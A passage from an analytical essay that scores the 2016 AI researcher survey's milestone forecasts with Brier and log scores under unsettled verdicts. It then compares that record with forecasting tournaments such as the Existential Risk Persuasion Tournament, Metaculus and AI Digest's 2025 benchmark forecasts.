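| Beat novices at half of Atari games after 20 minutes' play | 40% | 90% | Open | Unmet in February 2023 |
| Win a 5 km street race on two legs | 30% | 50% | Open | Unmet in February 2023 |
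| Translate speech after learning from subtitled films | 30% | 50% | Open | Unmet in February 2023 |
| Compose a top-forty song | 27.5% | 50% | Open | Unmet in February 2023 |
| Recognise an object seen once | 25% | 57% | Open | Unmet in February 2023 |
| Play a random new computer game | 25% | 50% | Open | Unmet in February 2023 |
| Translate a newly discovered language | 20% | 10% | Open | Unmet in February 2023 |
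| Work out the physics of a virtual world | 20% | 50% | Open | Unmet in February 2023 |
| Win at Go with a human's amount of practice | 10% | 55% | Open | Unmet in February 2023 |
| Write a best-seller | 1% | 10% | Open | Unmet in February 2023 |

Python, sorting and game explanation stay in the disputed group even though Levermore accepted all three. Better models can resolve doubts about quality, but not the dispute over Python, which was about what "given only" means.

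### The range of possible scores

Because 23 of the 32 verdicts are unsettled, the scores can only be given as wide ranges. The fixed-years answers get a Brier score of 0.18 and a log score of 0.56 if every unsettled verdict is decided in the respondents' favor, and 0.45 and 1.28 if every one is decided against them. For the fixed-probabilities answers, the Brier score ranges from 0.17 to 0.41 and the log score from 0.51 to 1.16. Always answering 50% would get a Brier score of 0.25 and a log score of 0.69.

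Neither end of these ranges is likely, because the verdicts would have to line up with the forecasts by coincidence. Levermore noticed in 2023 that AI had moved faster than expected in text and code and slower in games and robotics, which suggests more plausible cases. Each case counts at least twelve successes, the nine milestones marked "met" and the three disputed ones that Levermore accepted. Of the other twenty milestones, ten involve text, images, sound or mathematics, and ten involve games, robots or a virtual world. The table shows the scores if AI has met the milestones in neither group, one group or both.

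| Further milestones met | Total met | Fixed-years: Brier / log | Fixed-probabilities: Brier / log | Base rate: Brier / log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 0.246 / 0.71 | 0.310 / 0.89 | 0.234 / 0.66 |
| Text, images, sound, mathematics | 22 | 0.365 / 1.08 | 0.346 / 1.00 | 0.215 / 0.62 |
| Games, robots, virtual world | 22 | 0.279 / 0.79 | 0.206 / 0.61 | 0.215 / 0.62 |
| All | 32 | 0.398 / 1.16 | 0.243 / 0.72 | 0 / 0 |

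The respondents do poorly in most of these cases. The fixed-years answers beat a constant 50% only in the first row, by 0.004 on the Brier score, and even there they lose on the log score. One more success among the milestones they put at 40% or below would erase that lead unless another verdict offset it. The fixed-probabilities answers beat the base rate only in the third row, which reverses the pattern Levermore saw. The base rate is hard to beat when nearly everything has happened, but anyone could have forecast a constant 50% in 2016.

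The second row is the natural extrapolation from 2023, and it would be the worst result for the respondents' ranking of the milestones. On those verdicts, the fixed-years group gave an average of 38% to the milestones that AI met and 45% to the ones it didn't, so the respondents would have done better by reversing their ranking. But this row is right only if AI can write a best-seller and decipher a newly discovered language as well as a team of experts, which is a strong assumption to make without evidence.

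A judge who knew nothing about the twenty remaining milestones could give each an even chance of having been met. The expected Brier score would then be 0.32 for the fixed-years answers and 0.28 for the fixed-probabilities answers, both worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% throughout. This is more a warning that the favourable score of 0.21 at 5.5 years may not last than a finding about the respondents.

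### Too slow or too fast?

The two groups also disagreed about how many milestones AI would meet in total. Their probabilities add up to 12.9 milestones by mid-2026 for the fixed-years group and 18.4 for the fixed-probabilities group. If AI has met only the twelve above, the fixed-years total was almost exactly right and the fixed-probabilities total was much too high. The higher total would be right if AI has met six or seven more.

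Sorting the fixed-years answers by size shows where the first group is already in trouble:

| Fixed-years answer | Milestones | Expected successes | Counted so far | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 50% | 16 | 3.7 | 4 | 12 |
| Exactly 50% | 9 | 4.5 | 6 | 3 |
| Above 50% | 7 | 4.7 | 2 | 5 |
| All | 32 | 12.9 | 12 | 20 |

Of the milestones this group thought unlikely, about as many have already been met as it expected, and twelve are still undecided. If any of those twelve are met, the group's forecasts will look too cautious. Of the seven milestones it thought likely, only poker and transcription are settled. About three of the other five (StarCraft 2, Angry Birds, laundry, LEGO and imitating a singer) would have to be met to match the group's forecasts.

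The fixed-years group gave the Putnam competition milestone a 5% chance, so counting it as met adds 0.028 to the group's Brier score. If it were counted as unmet and the other verdicts in the first row stayed the same, the group would score 0.218, slightly better than the base rate's 0.226. Inferring that it was met puts the group slightly behind the base rate. Theorem proving, also given 5%, would add another 0.028 if it were counted as met.

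The log score is even more sensitive to the best-seller question. The median answer was 1%, and if a leading lab could have produced a novel or story good enough for the list, this one answer would raise the average log score by 0.14 and the average Brier score by 0.03. It would be unwise to rely much on either score, since no current evidence settles whether such a book is feasible.

### Nine milestones decide the other score

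The fixed-probabilities answers have a different problem. Fifteen of the 32 milestones, including a robot assembling any LEGO set, stand at exactly 50% at ten years, so each gets a Brier penalty of 0.25 whether or not it has happened. Together they add 0.117 to the average.

Four more milestones have forecasts between 55% and 65%: the essay, amateur translation, recognising an object seen once, and Go with a human's amount of practice. Each can move the score by at most 0.01. That leaves thirteen milestones with strong forecasts, nine at 90% and four at 10% or less. The Putnam, poker, image grouping and simple factual questions are already counted as met.

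The other nine decide the result. Respondents gave 90% to sorting, telephone banking, StarCraft 2, Angry Birds, laundry and the Atari games after 20 minutes' play. They gave 10% to theorem proving, a best-seller and a newly discovered language. If *k* of these nine have gone against the forecast, then

$$\text{Brier score} = B + 0.025\,k$$

where *B* is between 0.168 and 0.185, depending on translation, object recognition and Go. The respondents beat a constant 50% if no more than two of the nine have gone wrong, and lose to it if four or more have. With three, the lesser milestones decide.

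So this group's ten-year record depends mostly on questions such as whether a leading lab could build a robot that folds laundry as fast as a shop employee. Three of the nine questions are about games, and one of those, on Angry Birds, may never be properly tested. If a judge marks it unmet only because nobody has shown a winning system, the respondents get a penalty of 0.81 for a forecast that could have been right.

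### Why so many answers are exactly ten years

The fifteen milestones at 50% are there because respondents had to name the years themselves, and ten is an easy number to name. Of the 96 median dates in the fixed-probabilities table, 67 are multiples of five and 24 are exactly ten years. Those 24 belong to 24 different milestones, so three-quarters of the milestones have a date at ten years, where the fixed-years group had to give a probability. This makes the ten-year comparison unusually simple, but it also means that most of the probabilities in it result from respondents' preference for round numbers.

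The fixed-years group rounded too. Its ten-year medians are multiples of five for 29 of the 32 milestones, and nine are exactly 50%. In that form, an answer of 50% can be a considered estimate or an admission of ignorance, and both get the same score. Respondents to the other form were given the 50% and asked for the date, so an answer of ten years doesn't suggest that the person had no idea. She may have been quite sure that the milestone would take longer than five years.

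The integrated Brier score shows this, while a single cut-off at ten years does not. With the usual answers of 10% at 5 years and 50% at 10, and straight lines between them, a milestone that stays unmet for all ten years scores 0.05. One that AI meets after 6.5 years, roughly when ChatGPT appeared, scores 0.15. Respondents score well for expecting little early progress, but less well when a milestone is met early. For this group, the integrated score is the better choice at ten years if judges can date each success.

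### One more year of doubt

The survey's definition of "feasible" includes a one-year allowance, so these verdicts stay open after the forecasts' due date. If a lab unveils a system in May 2027 that folds laundry to the required standard, the lab will have done the task less than a year after the forecasts came due, so on a literal reading the task was feasible in time.

A stricter judge would ask how the lab did it. If the project depended on a model or method that nobody had in mid-2026, a lab that started in June 2026 might have succeeded only because someone else developed it in the meantime. The survey's wording doesn't exclude such help, but it would be odd to call a task feasible when it depended on a discovery that nobody had yet made.

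The 2026 Olympiad ran from 10 to 20 July, starting twelve days after the last of the ten-year forecasts came due, and most of the open problems that Todd counts were solved even later. All of these results fall within the allowance. In June, systems that could get a perfect score in July were plainly achievable within a year, so the Olympiad raises no real difficulty. For theorem proving, however, the choice between the literal and the strict reading could already change the verdict.

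Only the open milestones can change status, since they may still turn out to have been feasible. A scorer who wants final figures should wait until the end of June 2027. One who can't wait could follow Levermore's method and compare the public record of October 2026 with the forecasts for October 2025, about 9.3 years after the survey. For the fixed-probabilities answers, this also breaks most of the ties at 50%. A milestone with dates of 5 and 10 years has a forecast probability of about 44% by then, so its penalty is 0.20 if unmet and 0.31 if met.

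With the fixed-years answers, this requires an assumption about the years in between, because their earliest probability is for ten years.

### Converting the ten-year answers to earlier dates

In 2023, a reader of Levermore's post proposed such an assumption so that he could score the fixed-years answers early. It treats each milestone as having the same chance of arriving in every year until it does, like a radioactive atom that is as likely to decay next year as this year. The probability that the milestone is feasible within *t* years is then

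$$P(t)=1-e^{-\lambda t},\qquad \lambda=-\frac{\ln(1-P(10))}{10}$$

where λ is the constant rate of arrival. (The reader's formula for λ was upside down, which would have made almost every milestone a near-certainty within months.) For the top-forty song, the median answer was 27.5% at ten years. This gives λ = 0.032 a year and a probability of about 16% at 5.5 years. A straight line from zero, which Levermore suggested as an alternative, gives 15%.

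On all 32 milestones, using Levermore's 2023 verdicts, the fixed-years answers get a Brier score of 0.200 with the constant rate and 0.201 with the straight line, slightly better than the other group's 0.21. One reason is that the fixed-years group gave StarCraft 2 and Angry Birds somewhat lower probabilities at that date. The reader had guessed that the fixed-years answers would score worse because they put most milestones later, but nobody did the calculation at the time.

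But respondents probably didn't believe in a constant rate. A constant rate that gives 50% at ten years, for example, must give 75% at twenty. The median answer at twenty years is higher than a constant rate predicts for 22 of the 32 milestones, lower for nine and the same for one. For the top-forty song, a constant rate predicts 47% and the median answer is 50%, while for the best-seller it predicts 2% and the median answer is 25%. For most milestones, respondents thought the chance per year would rise, so the conversion gives too much probability to the early years.

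The fixed-probabilities group thought so too. For a milestone with a 50% chance of happening within ten years, its most common answers implied only a 14% chance within 5.5 years, whereas a constant rate would imply 32%. Scaling down the fixed-years answers to match that shape raises their score at 5.5 years from 0.20 to 0.24. The published score of 0.21 lies between the two, so the answer to the reader's question depends on the assumed shape of the curve, which no respondent gave.

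## Forecasting tournaments with outcomes defined in advance

Much of the doubt about the survey's scores arises because its organisers never said how to decide whether a milestone had been met. In a forecasting tournament, the organisers fix the question, the date and the rule for deciding the answer before anyone forecasts. They often recruit several kinds of forecaster so that they can compare the groups' scores.

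### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, 169 people forecast dangers to humanity, including AI, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change. About half were superforecasters and the rest were subject experts, typically from universities, research labs and think tanks. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes how participants first forecast alone, then discussed the questions with people of their own type. Each group of superforecasters then merged with a group of experts for a second debate, after which everyone forecast again. Participants typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament. The organisers gave them reasons to be accurate and, according to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, to write arguments that improved other people's forecasts.

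By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the organisers' own summary, gives the probabilities that the two groups had assigned to what AI went on to achieve:

| Question | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice exams in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
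| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

For the first three rows, these are presumably the chances of a score at least as high as the real one. If a forecaster is well calibrated, such chances are spread evenly between 0% and 100% and average about 50%. With *n* independent questions whose chances add up to *s*, where *s* is at most 1, a total that low has a probability of

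$$\frac{s^n}{n!}$$

This is about one in 1,000 for the superforecasters and one in 25 for the experts.

The Olympiad question shouldn't really be in the average. Forecasters had to give the year in which AI would win gold, so nobody could have scored their answers until it did. Including the question creates the same bias as scoring only the survey milestones that have been met. On the other three questions, which had a fixed date, the averages are 12% for the superforecasters and 30% for the experts, and the probabilities become about one in 120 and one in eight. The superforecasters still look far too cautious, but the experts' result could easily be bad luck. Even one in 120 overstates the evidence, because a better language model will tend to raise all three scores at once.

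The superforecasters were cautious partly because they didn't know the latest results. Steinhardt (2023), in *AI forecasting two years in*, notes that their first forecasts gave only a 5% chance that the MATH score would exceed 55% in 2024. They had not taken into account that a model called Minerva had just raised the record from 7% to 50%. The respondents who predicted in 2022 that AI's poker victory was five years away made a similar mistake.

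The experts' lead on AI may also come partly from expecting rapid technological progress in general, rather than from knowledge of AI. In the same tournament, both groups expected too much progress in climate technology, and the experts were further off. For 2024, the superforecasters' median forecast for carbon dioxide captured directly from the air was 0.32 million tonnes a year and the experts' was 0.60, but the actual figure was 0.01. The experts also expected green hydrogen to be cheaper than the superforecasters did, and it turned out more expensive than either group expected.

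### Simple algorithms and medians

Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The gap between the best and worst groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance. Both did far better than a sample of the educated public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

But individual participants failed to beat two simple algorithms, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this partly to the choice of questions, many of which concerned rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. For the 2016 survey, a no-change forecast would give every milestone a 0% chance, which is much easier to beat.

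Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by roughly one standard deviation. This gave weak evidence that the medians beat "no change", but not that they beat the trend. Levermore's score of 0.21 for the survey is for median forecasts, so it already includes any such benefit.

The organisers had also hoped to learn whose long-run forecasts to believe. They compared participants' accuracy on the 38 questions with their estimates of various risks by 2100, and found correlations close to zero, none of them statistically significant. More accurate forecasters therefore don't seem to hold distinctive views about these risks, and using only their estimates would not have changed the tournament's long-run forecasts very much. The comparison can't show whether short-run skill is relevant to long-run judgement, because nobody yet knows which risk estimates are right.

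### Metaculus and the meaning of 0.207

Metaculus has a longer record on AI, and a dispute over that record was about how to interpret a Brier score almost identical to the survey's. The site publishes two combined forecasts. The Community Prediction is a median that gives more weight to recent forecasts. The Metaculus Prediction gives more weight to people with good records, then moves the result away from 50% to correct for the caution that averaging introduces.

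In March 2023 Grilo pointed out that the Community Prediction had a Brier score of 0.237 in the site's "artificial intelligence" category, which he called close to random. Metaculus replied with a review of all its resolved questions in several AI categories, 64 of them yes-or-no questions and 88 about a number or date:

| | Brier score, 64 yes-or-no questions | Ranked score, 88 numerical questions |
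|---|---|---|
| Community Prediction | 0.207 | 0.096 |
| Metaculus Prediction | 0.182 | 0.103 |
| Baseline | 0.25 | 0.172 |

The ranked score here is the continuous ranked probability score, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Its baseline spreads probability evenly over the range the question allows.

Metaculus argued that a Brier score of 0.207 was far from chance. It noted that even a perfectly calibrated forecaster expects a worse score on any question whose true probability is between about 30% and 70%. When it simulated outcomes assuming the community's forecasts were perfectly calibrated, they scored worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time. It concluded that the forecasts can't be called near chance if the data can't rule out perfect calibration.

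That conclusion doesn't follow, because a base-rate forecast is perfectly calibrated too. The simulation shows that 0.207 is a respectable score for forecasts with those probabilities, but a critic could still object that the probabilities were too close to 50% to be very useful.

The base rate is the better test. In Grilo's narrower category, 36.5% of the yes-or-no questions came out "yes", so forecasting 36.5% every time would have given a Brier score of 0.232. The Community Prediction did slightly worse, at 0.237, while the Metaculus Prediction did much better, at 0.168. "Close to random" was therefore a fair description of the simple median in that category, but not of the site's best forecast.

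The evidence for Metaculus is stronger on the numerical questions. In its resampling test, the probability that luck explained the community's lead over the baseline was less than one in 1,000. However, the baseline is weak because it spreads probability evenly over a wide range, so a lot of it falls on values that no informed person expects. The Metaculus Prediction did slightly worse than the community on these questions. One of the review's authors explained that the community was already overconfident on its worst numerical questions, and that the Metaculus Prediction made this worse by pushing the community's forecasts further from the middle.

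The community's 0.207 is close to the survey's 0.21, but Metaculus users can update their forecasts until a question closes, and the score averages over the question's full duration. In the narrower AI category, Grilo reported that the Community Prediction scored 0.198 at resolution, 0.240 six months earlier and 0.254 a year earlier. The year-earlier score covers only 13 questions, and the Metaculus Prediction scored 0.107 on the same questions at that point. Still, the survey's respondents answered 5.5 years before Levermore's cut-off and could not revise their forecasts.

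### Laplace's rule

Laplace's rule of succession is a way to estimate a base rate without hindsight. If *k* of *n* earlier questions came out "yes", it gives the next one a probability of

$$\frac{k+1}{n+2}$$

For example, after three successes in ten, the forecast is 4/12, or 33%. *Metaculus’ predictions are much better than low-information priors* (Grilo, 2023) applied the rule to each yes-or-no question, using earlier questions that shared a category with it.

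| Questions | Laplace's rule | Community Prediction | Metaculus Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.247 | 0.127 | 0.122 |
| AI categories | 0.248 | 0.210 | 0.160 |
| "AI Milestones" only | 0.200 | 0.219 | 0.091 |

The Community Prediction improved on the rule by 49% over all questions but by only 15% on AI. For the Metaculus Prediction, the gains were 51% and 35%. Grilo could apply the rule to 56 AI questions, while the site's scores cover 64, but that mismatch can hardly explain such a large difference. AI questions may be harder, or the other categories may contain more questions with a nearly certain answer, on which any attentive person gets an excellent score.

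The last row is closest to the survey's subject, and there the community did slightly worse than the rule. But that row covers only seven questions, too few to support a conclusion.

Laplace's rule was also a weak baseline. It scored almost the same as forecasting 50% on every question, although only 34% of Metaculus's yes-or-no questions had resolved "yes". Forecasting 34% on every question would have scored about 0.224, though nobody knew that share in advance.

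Forecasters also had only modest success in a prize tournament on the same site. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, commissioned forecasts of AI progress in 2019, and 69 of the 111 questions had clear answers by June 2023. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) reports an average log score of 0.701, compared with 2.17 for all numerical questions on the site. (On this version of the scale, higher is better and an evenly spread forecast scores zero.) Forecasters expected too little progress on benchmarks and too much growth in computing power and in the number of papers. These errors cancelled, so Prieto found no overall bias towards fast or slow progress. Errors cancelled in much the same way in the 2016 survey's accurate total.

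### Forecasts for 2025

More recent forecasters have done better on benchmarks. AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, asked its readers at the end of 2024 and in early 2025 to predict the year ahead, and 421 people answered. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, reviewed the results:

| Benchmark | Level when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
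| RE-Bench (machine learning research tasks) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software faults) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

The medians were too low on four of the five, though only slightly on two of them. One of those two was for FrontierMath, where the record jumped to about 24% when OpenAI announced its o3 model while people were still answering. Epoch AI says that forecasts made before the announcement were roughly 30% too low and later ones about 10% too high, so the combined median was accurate partly because it mixed the two.

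Some respondents also gave 80% ranges. For the benchmarks, these ranges contained the true value 81% of the time on average, close to the ideal 80%, but everyone forecast the same five results, so this amounts to only five tests. For the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, only 58% of the ranges contained the true value. The median forecast was $16 billion and the result was $30.4 billion.

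AI Digest recruited this unusual group of forecasters mainly through its newsletter and social media, and half of them expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030. Their accuracy on benchmarks may come from following AI closely, or from optimism in a year of fast progress. Those who expected high-level machine intelligence after 2030 scored slightly better on the benchmark questions than those who expected it sooner, but the difference was not significant (*p* = 0.39). As in the persuasion tournament, short-run accuracy did not support one long-run view over another.

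The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* announced a second survey of this kind, whose forecasts resolve at the end of the year.

### The expert panel

The Forecasting Research Institute also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public every month. Its early results suggest that experts still underestimate AI progress.

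In late 2025 the panel forecast the best accuracy on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* cites this as a sign that the median expert substantially underestimates progress.

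A reader replied that the test had only 15 problems, so 33% meant five correct answers, and that earlier models had together already solved three different problems. A score of five out of 15 has a standard error of nearly two. Luck can also only push the result up, because the problems change over time but the highest score stands. The experts' forecast for 2026 was very probably too low, but five correct answers are too few to show that AI is four years ahead of it.

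In the round of April and May 2026, participants forecast the 80% time horizon, a measure from METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do. This horizon is the length of software task, measured by how long a human expert needs, that an AI model completes 80% of the time. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The median forecasts for the longest horizon by the end of 2026 were 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, with a horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes.

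This already exceeds the public's median and is only 18 minutes below the experts'. To grow from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by the end of December, the horizon would have to double about every seven months, but it doubled in less than three weeks. However, the record moves in jumps when METR measures a new model, so one early jump doesn't establish the pace for the year. The forecasts resolve at the end of December.

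### Advance rules and their gaps

Writing the rules in advance reduces disputes about outcomes but doesn't end them. AI Digest asked forecasters whether OpenAI would raise its rating of the risk from AI persuasion. OpenAI removed that category from its framework in April 2025, so the organisers had to void the question. OSWorld's developers changed most of its tasks in July 2025, so the forecasts and the result refer to somewhat different tests. Readers of Steinhardt's post argued over whether a system that could run code was eligible for the MATH question. Someone had ruled out calculators in a comment on one version of the question in early 2022, but the wording of another version may not have excluded them.

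These are smaller problems than deciding whether telephone banking annoys customers. But it is just as hard to decide whether an outcome has happened when organisers ask about something as broad as the survey's high-level machine intelligence. One question in the persuasion tournament is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists, to which superforecasters gave 1% and experts 9%. The expert panel has a question on when most of its own members will agree that it exists. The median expert gives that an 80% chance of happening before 2100 and, if it does, a median date of 2050. Both questions guarantee a clear answer by naming the judge in advance, but forecasters then have to predict that judge's opinion as well as the technology.

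### What carries over to the researcher surveys

The survey's respondents had worse conditions than almost anyone in these tournaments. They had little time, randomly assigned questions and no reward for accuracy, while Metaculus users can choose questions they know something about. These conditions might explain the respondents' mistakes.

The evidence on whether effort and incentives improve forecasts is mixed. In 2022 Steinhardt had the impression that experts underestimated progress on benchmarks even more than the forecasters he had hired. A year later, he judged that the experts in the persuasion tournament had done better than the superforecasters. He suspects that effort explains part of the difference, because he had heard the earlier opinions in informal conversation, while the tournament asked for formal forecasts with some money at stake. He adds that experts who volunteer to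 forecast may also be better at it. In Prieto's prize tournament, however, forecasts scored worse than the site's average despite the money, though the questions may have been harder. A proper test would reward some forecasters and not others on the same questions, and neither comparison did this.

The persuasion tournament closed at the end of October 2022, a few months after the 2022 survey and a month before ChatGPT came out. Its participants had dozens of hours, prizes and opponents to argue with, but they too underestimated what language models would soon be able to do. So lack of effort can't be the only reason the 2022 survey's dates for language milestones were so late. The same researchers would probably have missed much of this progress even in a better-designed survey that summer.

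The size of the errors in benchmark forecasts doesn't carry over to milestone forecasts, because a benchmark score can be missed by a little or a lot, while a milestone is either reached or not. The median forecast for SWE-bench Verified was about seven points too high, which a scorer can count as a near miss. If AI Digest had asked only whether the score would pass 85%, the same belief would have produced a confident "yes" and a heavy penalty. The survey's milestones are all yes-or-no outcomes, so a machine that folds laundry slightly too slowly counts the same as one that can't pick up a shirt. Benchmarks make the scoring fairer, but even a good RE-Bench forecast covers only performance on that benchmark. Epoch AI notes that RE-Bench's tasks are much tidier than real AI research, where the code runs to millions of lines and many jobs go on at once.
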